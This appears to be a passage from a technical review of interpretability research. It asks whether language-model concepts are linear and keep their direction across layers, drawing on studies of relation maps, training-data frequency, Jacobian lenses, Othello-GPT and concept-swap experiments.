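### What the relation map contains

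More recent results suggest that the matrix W depends less on the relation than its name implies. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide variation between relations in OLMo-3-7B, where the map agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then split the map into the constant b and the subject term βWs, and swapped the subject terms of two relations that apply to the same subjects. The table gives the number of subjects for which each combination produced the right answer. The entity lens, in the second-to-last column, replaces the subject term with one computed from the prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation.

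| Constant taken from | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | With the entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

In all 22 countries, the capital is not the largest city, so the two relations have different answers. Combining the capital constant with the subject term for largest cities still gave the capital for 12 of them. The constant therefore appears to specify the question, while the subject term supplies what the model is ready to output about the subject.

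If so, whether a relation is linear should depend mostly on how prominently the subject's hidden state expresses the answer. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues measured how highly the entity lens, a relative of the Jacobian lens, ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the relation maps. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in three of those the plain logit lens predicted the accuracy better. This evidence is correlational. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated because they chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used for scoring.

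The scoring also makes some relations look more linear than they are. The usual method compares only the first token of the answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model gave an answer that began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always outputs "University" is scored correct on all 54. A relation with two possible answers, such as the gender of a first name, is also easy to get right with little information from the subject.

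### How often the facts appear in the training data

How prominent an answer is might in turn depend on the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they counted within the actual training sequences, across about two trillion tokens, at eight points during training. They measured linearity by the share of edits like the trumpet-to-guitar one that succeeded.

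The average number of co-occurrences in a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with this share. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain number of co-occurrences, the average success rate of the edits exceeded 90%:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
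| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training were already linear at that point, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression on one model's linearity scores and used it to estimate how often an object appeared in the other model's training data, without access to that data. The estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of cases in GPT-J and 49% in OLMo.

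A model can answer factual questions correctly without the linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The average star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times. Some other mechanism must produce those answers. Conversely, edits for foods and their countries succeeded 65% of the time at a point in training when the model's accuracy was only 42%.

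Every relation in a model passes through the same output layer, so the softmax alone cannot explain why the relation for capitals is linear and the one for constellations is not. The softmax could still matter in combination with frequency. Jiang and colleagues prove that under gradient descent, directions align in the limit of long training. Pairs that occur more often receive more updates. The reader view could make a similar prediction, since frequent facts are useful to more of the later blocks. Merullo and colleagues observed frequencies without varying them, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

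### One map for each input

If a map only has to work for a single input, it can be exact. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed how to obtain one from the model's own weights. Many current models have no added constants in their matrix multiplications, and each of their nonlinear steps is the product of a factor that depends on the input and a part that is linear. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and a common activation function multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1. Golden computed the size, the attention weights and the gates for one text and then held them fixed while taking derivatives. The remaining network is linear, and the final hidden state is

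y = J(1) x(1) + J(2) x(2) + …

where x(i) is the input embedding of token i and J(i) is a matrix. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, this sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of around one in a million at standard precision.

A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the strongest directions decode to plausible next words such as "most" and "one". In several models, some of these directions also decode to words related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

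An exact linear map for one input is no evidence for a linear feature, because there is always a matrix that maps a given nonzero vector to any other vector. A linear feature needs one reading vector that works across inputs, but Golden's matrices differ for every text. They don't hold even for small changes to a text's embeddings, because those changes also alter the model's normalization sizes, attention weights and gates.

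The XOR network shows what goes wrong. Its feed-forward block computes the concept a as

x + b − 2 ReLU(x + b − 1)

For three of the four possible states, the ReLU is off, and the network computes a as x + b, along the direction (1, 1, 0). For the state (1, 1, 0), the ReLU is on, and the network computes a as 2 − x − b, along the opposite direction. Each formula is exact for its own inputs, but no single linear probe can recover a for all four states. Steering along the local direction also fails. At the state (1, 0, 0), the formula x + b predicts that adding (0.5, 0.5, 0) will raise the network's value for a from 1 to 2, but the addition switches the ReLU on, and the value falls to 0.

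## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

Under the affine transfer argument, a concept can be linear at every layer and still change direction. Several recent studies measured how much concept directions differ between layers and from the output's directions.

### Three vectors for one word

A gender direction can mean that the word just read is female (in input embeddings) or that a candidate next word is female (in unembedding rows). In hidden states, it can mean that the text so far makes a female word likely next, as "The king married the" does for "queen". Park and colleagues call final hidden states "embeddings", so their "embedding representation" of gender describes contexts, not input embeddings.

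If the toy model had tied matrices, with the same vectors serving as input embeddings and unembedding rows, its state would start at (2, 1) on reading "queen". If the layers added nothing, the logits would be 5 for "queen", 3 for "king" and −2 for "table", so the model would predict "queen" again. To predict a different word, the layers have to move the state away from the row for "queen". In an untied model, the gender direction among input embeddings need not resemble the one among unembedding rows.

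The vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it can differ even in the final layer. Park and colleagues define the vector that changes a concept using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that differ in the odds of a female next word but not in the odds for independent concepts. Gender has a context direction w if the hidden states in every such pair differ by a positive multiple of w. By their Lemma 2.4, w then has, like a steering vector, a positive dot product with the gender direction v in the unembedding matrix and a zero dot product with the directions of independent concepts. The positive dot product requires only that the angle between w and v is less than 90 degrees. If v = (0, 1) and the direction for royalty, an independent concept, is (1, 10), then w must be a positive multiple of (−10, 1), which is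 84 degrees from v. A large angle between a steering vector and an output direction therefore doesn't prove that they belong to different concepts.

Their estimate of w, which is v multiplied by the inverse of the unembedding rows' covariance matrix, also predicts how the two vectors differ. Let e(1), e(2), … be the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary independently, with variances λ(1), λ(2), … from largest to smallest. Then

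v = c(1) e(1) + c(2) e(2) + …

w = [c(1) / λ(1)] e(1) + [c(2) / λ(2)] e(2) + …

Dividing by the variances shrinks the high-variance components and enlarges the low-variance ones. With variances of 4 and 0.25, v = (5, 1) becomes w = (1.25, 4), and the share of squared length along the high-variance axis falls from 96% to 9%. The angle between v and w is about 61 degrees.

### Where concept directions lie in the unembedding matrix

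Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared the two kinds of direction in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs, covering verb forms, grammar, meaning and language. For each concept, they subtracted one word's final-layer hidden state from the other's in each pair and averaged the differences.

They then ordered the directions e(1), e(2), … by variance and kept a running total of the share of the concept vector's squared length along each. Their score, the Gini deviation, is the signed area between this running total and the running total of the variance. It is zero if the concept vector is spread across the directions in the same way as the variance, positive if it lies more along high-variance directions and negative if it lies more along low-variance ones. In the two-dimensional example, v would score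 slightly above zero and w far below it.

The concept vectors from hidden states scored below zero in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28. Differences between unembedding rows for the same concepts scored above zero. The table gives the four models in which Acharya and colleagues also tested random pairs of words:

| Model | Unembedding rows, random pairs | Unembedding rows, concept pairs | Final hidden states, concepts |
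|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 | −0.356 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 | −0.140 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 | −0.389 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 | −0.436 |

The −0.28 overstates the effect, because random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28. They score negatively because a random direction spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, while the variance is concentrated in a few. The concepts scored lower than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.08 on average. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues offer linear probes as independent confirmation. The probes scored −0.185 on Qwen2.5-3B, but random directions in that model scored −0.175. The difference in sign between hidden states and unembedding rows is better supported, because the rows for concept pairs scored higher than random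 pairs of rows in all four models.

They also found that the average score was −0.009 at the input embedding, −0.171 after the first layer, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. More than half of the change happened in the first layer. The final hidden states still did not match the arrangement of the unembedding rows, so the mismatch is not confined to the middle layers. But two perpendicular directions can have the same score, so a steady score does not mean that a concept keeps its direction.

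Acharya and colleagues interpret the change of sign as the network rotating concepts into low-variance directions. Park and colleagues' formula for w predicts a similar tilt toward low-variance directions at the final layer, without any rotation between layers. The prediction applies only loosely here, because the hidden states come from a word the model has just read, while the unembedding rows describe possible next words. The experiment doesn't separate this difference in meaning from the difference between measuring a concept and changing it.

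The project began as a test of Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the covariance matrix was supposed to help map concept vectors from one language to another. Using the matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. A fake covariance matrix with the same variances but random directions beat the rotation in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no advantage.

### One rotation per layer in a small model

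Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) studied fewer models but followed them layer by layer. He trained nine transformers from scratch on 8.9 billion tokens of web text, changing only the random seed. Each has 12 layers, 768 entries in the hidden state, 125 million parameters and tied matrices, like the smallest GPT-2. The results below are for the five runs that produced a usable model. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it covers only one architecture at one small size, so its results may not carry over to large models.

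To measure whether a block's output points towards the prediction, Oskin passed the vector the block adds through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary token. He then measured the angle between these scores and the model's final logits. For attention blocks, the angle was 75 to 96 degrees at every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the last layer. Unrelated vectors would also be about 90 degrees apart, so these measurements show a lack of alignment rather than active avoidance of the output's directions.

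In a separate experiment, Oskin tested for avoidance by taking the vectors that attention copies between positions and rotating them towards the output's directions. A 10-degree rotation raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and at 20 degrees the ratio was 84. When each position kept its own rotated vector, so that attention did not average across positions, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

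Oskin infers from the rotation experiment that attention keeps copied content away from the output's directions because it would otherwise mix up predictions from different positions. In "Long live the", the position of "Long" may favour "live" as its next word. If attention copied that prediction to the position of "the", it would also raise the logit of "live" after "the". If Oskin is right, this would be a reason for middle layers not to follow the direct part of the gradient, which pushes every layer towards the output's directions. The explanation does not cover feed-forward blocks, which don't mix positions but write just as far from those directions. Oskin suggests that they write in the directions that already hold the content they work on.

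He then asked how concept directions change between neighbouring layers. For each pair of layers, he fitted the rotation R that minimises the total squared difference between XR and Y, where X and Y are the hidden states of the first layer and the next. The fit used about 250,000 hidden states and no information about concepts. When he applied this rotation to a set of concept directions, it predicted their position in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Assuming that the directions had not moved gave an R² of 0.76. A rotation fitted on some texts kept 98 to 99% of this agreement on others.

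The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. If every turn were in the same plane, a direction would be almost perpendicular to its starting point after three layers. If the turns were in unrelated planes, the cosine between a direction and its starting point would be multiplied by about 0.87 at each layer, falling to roughly 0.45 after six.

Oskin traces the rotation to the way a layer responds to its input. Suppose that a layer adds approximately Ah to the hidden state h, for some matrix A, so the next state is (I + A)h, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, let

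A = [0, −0.55; 0.55, 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Then (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.55) and (0, 1) becomes (−0.55, 1), so both turn by 29 degrees and grow slightly longer. A symmetric A, with equal entries on either side of its diagonal, would stretch the space along fixed axes and not turn it. Training gives no reason for A to be symmetric, because the matrices with which a block reads and writes are separate. In Oskin's models, A was nearly as far from symmetric as a random matrix.

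A fixed rotation per layer fits the affine transfer argument, since it changes a concept's direction and keeps the concept linear. However, the layers are not close to affine in every respect. Oskin compared the best linear fit to a layer's additions with its average Jacobian. The two would be identical for an affine layer, but their cosine was 0.44. The cosine rose to 0.98 on artificial hidden states drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, where theory predicts agreement even if the layer is nonlinear. Two reasonable linear summaries of the same layer can therefore give different directions for a concept, which matters for decoders based on average Jacobians.

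The last few feed-forward blocks wrote almost all of the chosen token's logit, and the prediction did not come from rotating an earlier hidden state. Under the logit lens, the token that the model finally chose became the top token for good at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of positions. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation accounted for 38% of the change in the hidden state, and 64% of the resulting state lay outside any rotation of the earlier one. The state's length also grew by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause.

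These figures rule out a rotation over the last layers but not a general affine map. In the earlier English and Chinese example, the later layers also add new content, but they do so with the same matrix for every input.

### Training models to use the output's directions

Nothing in the architecture stops a middle layer from using the output's directions, so Oskin also tried to force it. He added a penalty to the training loss:

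penalty = α × average over layers of [cos θ(l) − 1]²

Here θ(l) is the angle between the logits decoded from layer l with the logit lens and the model's final logits, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Of 15 runs, six gave usable models, which the table compares with the five ordinary models. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether it prefers grammatical sentences. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

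| Measure | Ordinary training | Every layer pushed to the output's direction |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.266 | 0.258 |
| BLiMP accuracy | 0.805 | about 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| Effective dimensions, first seven layers | about 25 | 14 |

The effective number of dimensions is the square of the sum of the variances along the hidden states' principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It is ten when the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and about one when a single direction dominates. The pushed models used far fewer dimensions and scored almost the same, though the comparison leaves out the nine runs that failed.

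They also reached their answers through unusually large, opposing contributions. On average, the feed-forward blocks added 9,103 to the chosen token's logit, compared with 255 in the ordinary models, and the attention blocks subtracted 8,113. Another version of the penalty, which required each layer's decoded probabilities to match the final ones, clearly damaged performance. At its strongest setting, LAMBADA accuracy fell to 0.142 and perplexity rose to 28. Layers can be made to share the output's direction, but ordinary training did not produce this arrangement.

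Ordinary training does not seem to favor any other arrangement either. Oskin took two models trained from different seeds without any penalty and rotated one so that their unembedding matrices matched as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.81. Their concept directions were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within one model gave about 20 degrees, so noise does not explain the gap. The models' output layers largely agreed, but this did not determine the directions their middle layers used.

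In further runs, Oskin tried to train models with the first six layers perpendicular to the output and the last six aligned with it. Only two of eight runs finished. When he inserted a fixed random rotation between the two halves, seven of eight runs gave usable models, and a simpler rotation that swaps pairs of entries and flips signs worked in all nine. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the benchmark scores were about the same as in ordinary training. He also chose a random set of axes in advance and added a penalty that aligned the first six layers with them, again with little effect on the scores. The next-token loss apparently puts almost no constraint on which directions the middle layers use.

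### Concepts that peak more than once

Oskin's models are tiny, but there is related evidence from larger ones. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 models. At each layer l, he measured how far apart the texts with and without a concept are:

S(l) = distance between the two average hidden states / typical spread within a group

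S(l) often has several peaks across a model's depth. Henry divided each model into zones around these peaks and found 2.2 zones per concept on average. The number of zones depends on how small a peak he counts. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total number of zones for seven concepts from seven to ten.

In 34 cases with both a shallow and a deep peak, he compared the mean-difference vectors at the two peaks. Their average cosine was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. The vector that separates credible from doubtful text at one depth therefore overlaps only partly with the one that separates them at another.

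Henry leaves open whether the two peaks are separate features or one direction that turns gradually. If a direction turned at the rate found in Oskin's models, with each turn in an unrelated plane, about seven to 16 layers of rotation would produce cosines in this range. In one of Henry's examples, Pythia-1.4B separates texts about temporal order best at layers 4 and 12, which are eight layers apart. Gradual rotation is therefore plausible, although the rate could easily differ between models.

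Henry predicted that shallow peaks would reflect individual words and deep ones the meaning of whole passages. If so, the shallow vectors should resemble the input embeddings of words such as "reliable" and "dubious", but the cosine was about 0.02 at both depths. His claims also need some caution because the second version of the paper withdraws several from the first. The first version reported that concepts peak in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47, but his recalculation gave 0.05.

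### When angles begin to track predictions

Directions in middle layers could differ from the output's but be arranged similarly, with small angles between states that lead to similar predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, recorded the hidden state at each passage's fourth-to-last token, and measured the angle between each pair of states at every layer. They correlated these angles with how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the two passages.

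The angles between hidden states did not correlate with the predictions in the early layers, but the correlation became clearly positive in roughly the last third of the network. Ordinary distance between the states was not consistently related to the predictions, because it also depends on the states' lengths. Passages with shuffled words showed no consistent pattern. The softmax may explain why angles matter near the end. Multiplying the final hidden state by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, which makes the prediction sharper or flatter but does not change the ranking of the tokens.

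Haim and McNamee also steered the models on questions such as "Two months from March is". Changing the hidden state at the starting month shifted the answer when they did it in about the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the state at the last token, using the average states for other answers, worked in the last third. This still worked when they changed only the state's direction and kept its length, but changing only the length never worked.

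They interpret the switch as a change from processing the context to forming the prediction. The switch may also partly reflect where the information is, since the two interventions act on different tokens. Once attention has copied the month to the last token, editing the month's own position comes too late to change the prediction. The correlations on Wikipedia text avoid this problem and are better evidence that the geometry itself changes, though they do not show that late layers use the same directions as the unembedding rows.

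### Same direction and inherited linearity

These measurements are consistent with linear features existing in middle layers, and most of them begin by finding such features. But they are strong evidence against middle layers generally using the same direction for a concept as the output does. Oskin's results contradict that claim for his small models, and Henry's low cosines make it unlikely that a concept keeps one direction throughout larger networks. The directions may still partly overlap, as with the English words that Wendler and colleagues decoded from the middle layers of LLaMA-2.

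Whether middle layers inherit their linearity from the output is still an open question. If they do, a middle-layer probe should match the inherited direction Aᵀw rather than w itself, where w is the output's direction and A is the matrix that approximates the later layers. A close match would not prove that the output is the cause, because components in later blocks that read the feature could have shaped it, and the output could then have used it. A clear mismatch would be stronger evidence against inheritance, provided that A predicts the final states well along w.

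## Concepts that are linear in middle layers but absent from the next-token prediction

The affine transfer argument extends linearity from the output back to a middle layer, but only for concepts that the output expresses. Middle layers also hold concepts that don't appear in the next-token prediction, such as the plan for a rhyme at the end of a line. These concepts are the hardest test for the view that linearity in earlier layers comes from the output.

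### Four kinds of absence

A delayed concept affects only later words. When a model reads "Miles Davis", the instrument he plays has little effect on the next word but may determine a word two sentences later. The log-odds identity holds at that later position, where the model assigns probabilities to "trumpet" and "guitar". Extending the identity back to "Davis" requires a single matrix that approximates attention as well as the feed-forward blocks. Hernandez and colleagues found that such matrices worked well for almost half of the relations they studied, so the output argument can apply to some delayed concepts.

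A diffuse concept changes many logits slightly. Suppose that formal text raises the logits of 500 words by 0.05 each and lowers those of 500 others by 0.05. The odds between any two of these words change by about 10% at most, so no word pair stands out, and Park and colleagues' theorem about word pairs does not help. The softmax identity still does. For any weights c(y) that sum to zero,

c(1) log P(1) + c(2) log P(2) + … = h · [c(1) u(1) + c(2) u(2) + …]

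because the log Z terms cancel. With a weight of 1/500 on each formal word and −1/500 on each informal one, the left side is 0.1 higher for formal text, and a fixed vector reads it from the final hidden state. The output argument therefore covers diffuse concepts.

A conditional concept's effect on the logits depends on the context. In the XOR network, layer l stores b in its own entry, and the next block uses b to compute a. Switching b from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 6 when x is 0 and lowers them by 6 when x is 1. The concept has a large effect on every prediction, but its average effect is zero. The output doesn't explain why b is linear at layer l, but the reader view does, because the next block takes a dot product with b's direction.

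A silent concept lies along a direction that has almost no effect on the next-token prediction after unembedding. Adding a vector to the final hidden state changes no log-odds if the vector has the same dot product with every unembedding row. With 50,000 rows of 4,096 entries, there may be no direction that meets this condition exactly, but there can be a near-null space, a set of directions along which the rows hardly differ.

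A direction orthogonal to every unembedding row can still affect the prediction through the final normalisation. Suppose the toy state (3, −0.5) has a third entry, and every unembedding row has a zero in that position. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are −0.57 when this entry is 0 and −0.34 when it is 4, because normalisation divides a longer vector by a larger number. The ranking of the tokens stays the same and only the model's confidence changes. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found neurons in several language models that appear to regulate confidence in this way.

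The output argument cannot explain why a concept is linear along a silent direction, one with no direct effect on the logits. In a middle layer, such a direction can still affect the logits indirectly, because later blocks can read it as easily as any other and write their results along directions that the unembedding matrix responds to.

### Who owns a disc in Othello

Disc ownership in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict the next move in records of Othello games, is a clear example of a conditional concept because it has no fixed effect on the logit of any move. A player may place a disc on an empty square if a straight line from that square passes over one or more of the opponent's discs and ends at one of the player's own. On a line with two discs, giving the near disc to the opponent therefore makes the move legal if the player owns the far disc, and otherwise changes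 nothing. Each disc also lies on several lines, so changing its owner can make one move legal and another illegal.

Disc ownership is nonetheless linear in the middle layers. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the 99% accurate probes that Lee and colleagues cite. They also added a probe's direction to the hidden states to change a disc's owner, and the model's predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board. Later blocks evidently read ownership along that direction and combine it with other discs to find the legal moves. This fits the reader view better than the inheritance view.

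It is less clear whether the model distinguishes between boards that allow the same moves. A probe that is 99% accurate gets fewer than one of the 64 squares wrong on average, so it probably recovers many discs that don't affect the current legal moves. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned models pretrained on Othello games to output the board. The models' boards often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same next moves as the true boards.

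The results are compatible if the model stores the whole board but gives more weight to the parts that affect its next prediction. A probe trained on many labelled boards can find a weak signal, while fine-tuning tends to build on the strongest signals. If the model does store the board this way, the next-move loss still influences which features are prominent, even though it cannot explain why ownership is linear.

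### Beliefs that predict the same next symbol

Some sequences allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows exactly what the model should track. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. Someone who knows such a process but sees only its symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the belief states and recovered the arrangement of those states, which is a fractal for one process.

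Another of their processes repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. Suppose one context has just completed the triple 0 0 0, and a second is the same context followed by one more 0. Both end in 0, and in both the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two bits can be any of the four pairs after the first context, and only 00 or 11 after the second. The final hidden states for the two contexts could be identical without raising the loss on the next bit.

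Shai and colleagues found that the network still distinguishes beliefs that predict the same next symbol. For this process, they recovered the full arrangement of beliefs by combining the hidden states of all the layers. The last layer alone was not enough, as expected if it merges such beliefs. The difference between these beliefs is a delayed concept, since it first affects the prediction one position later. Losses at later positions could therefore have led the network to store it.

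They explain less well why the belief probabilities themselves are linear. Suppose that a process has two hidden states, A and B, and emits the symbol 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. As the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the log-odds of 1 against 0 rise by 0.85. As it rises from 0.75 to 1, they rise by 1.35. The softmax makes log-odds linear, so it does not exactly imply a representation that is linear in the probabilities. In practice, the log-odds and the probabilities are close enough to linearly related that a linear probe could easily fail to distinguish them, especially when beliefs stay near 0.5.

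### Peaks in the middle of the network

Truthfulness, sentiment and refusal usually have delayed and diffuse effects on the output. Whether a model will refuse a request affects the whole reply, yet the first word may be "I" in either case. Lee and colleagues report that probe performance for sentiment and toxicity peaks mid-network, while performance for the times and places of things that a text mentions levels off about halfway through the network and does not decline.

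Oscar Skean and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use hidden states to represent whole texts, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16% depending on the model. The best layers were often around the middle. Much of the information these tasks measure helps little in choosing the next token, so the last layer is less likely to keep it.

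A drop in steering near the end is weaker evidence that a concept has disappeared. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 10 of 30 passes through 20 more layers, whose attention blocks can move it to later positions. A vector added after layer 30 only shifts the logits at one position, so steering can weaken even if the concept's direction never changes. Researchers' selection rules can also exclude late layers. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found single directions that control refusal in 13 chat models, considered only the first 80% of the layers to exclude directions that merely suppress the logits of typical refusal words.

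If a linear probe for a concept works better at layer 15 than on the final hidden state, the later layers have made the concept harder to read linearly, so the softmax output cannot explain the extra linearity at layer 15.

### The average Jacobian

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is the most direct study of delayed concepts. Its Jacobian lens finds the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, at the same position or any later one.

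Let h(l, t) be the hidden state after layer l at position t, and z(t′) the final hidden state at position t′. For a single text, ∂z(t′)/∂h(l, t) is the Jacobian from one to the other, the kind of matrix that Hernandez and colleagues averaged for their relation maps. The lens uses the average over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

J(l) = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

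Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took z one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise. They then decoded a hidden state with

Jacobian lens = softmax(U norm[J(l) h(l)])

If J(l) is the identity matrix, the lens is the same as the logit lens. The vector that reads token y is J(l)ᵀu(y), which is the inherited direction Aᵀw with the average Jacobian J(l) in place of A. The lens is therefore a direct test of the affine transfer argument.

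The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it learns to predict the model's answer. When a question required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens decoded "red" starting 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but the best at finding intermediate steps on all six sets of test prompts.

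*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows which directions the lens can pick up. Any matrix splits into channels, each with an input direction v(i), a strength σ(i) and an output direction o(i). The lens vector for token y is then

σ(1) [o(1) · u(y)] v(1) + σ(2) [o(2) · u(y)] v(2) + …

An input direction does not contribute to any lens vector if its channel is weak or its output direction is silent. The lens is also likely to miss conditional concepts, such as b in the XOR network, because effects with opposite signs tend to cancel in the average. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore only weak evidence that it has no effect on the output.

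Researchers disagree about how much of the lens's content is delayed. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that count only effects at the present position or only effects at later ones, and report fairly similar results. Nanda, who replicated some of the findings for a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, reads the same comparison as showing that the present-only version barely improves on the logit lens and that most of the gain comes from later tokens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the average mathematically and conclude that it mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of future text.

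### Unspoken words

In the middle layers, the lens often ranks words highly that appear neither in the text nor in the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues call these unspoken words. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the lens decoded "spider" in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 to "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens decoded 21, 42 and 49, in the order a person would compute them. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens decoded "fight" at the start of the next line, before the model completed that line as "Prepared to face the coming fight."

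With layers numbered so that the last is 100, the decoded words were mostly noise up to about layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers lack recognisable concepts or the lens cannot detect them. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the lens decoded recognisable concepts that often persisted over several tokens. In the last few layers, it decoded the next token instead.

The lens vectors' average cosine with the matching rows of the unembedding matrix also rose from near zero to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58, and approached 1 at the end. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, while Oskin measured nearly perpendicular angles for the outputs of individual blocks. But the measurements are different. The skip connections carry every vector to the end unchanged, so the average Jacobian always includes the identity matrix, which pulls the lens vectors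 towards the unembedding rows. A high cosine does not show that the network stores a concept along the lens vector.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the network uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged pairs of concepts. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let c be the two coefficients that best express the hidden state h in terms of those vectors. The swap is

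h′ = h + V [swapped c − c]

If the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would change the state (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2), leaving everything perpendicular to the two vectors the same. After this swap, the model answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

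Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" vector overlaps with the "8" vector. In Nanda's replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so overlap may explain part of the effect there.

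The same vector also affected the answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were barely active in the lens before the swap, particularly numbers.

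In the most informative test, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all concepts, which is a standard way to obtain a linear feature. They then split each vector into a remainder and a combination of at most 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. The table gives the results on 90 two-step prompts.

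| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens coefficients held at their original values | 6% |

The small lens part produced most of the effect. The remainder also contributed, but mainly because later layers used it to rebuild the concept along the lens directions. So for these concepts, most of the vector a researcher would normally extract is unnecessary for the answer, and the part that matters lies along directions that the output defines. This is the strongest support yet for inheritance in the middle layers, but the concepts were chosen because they have single-word names.

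### Tasks that bypass the lens directions

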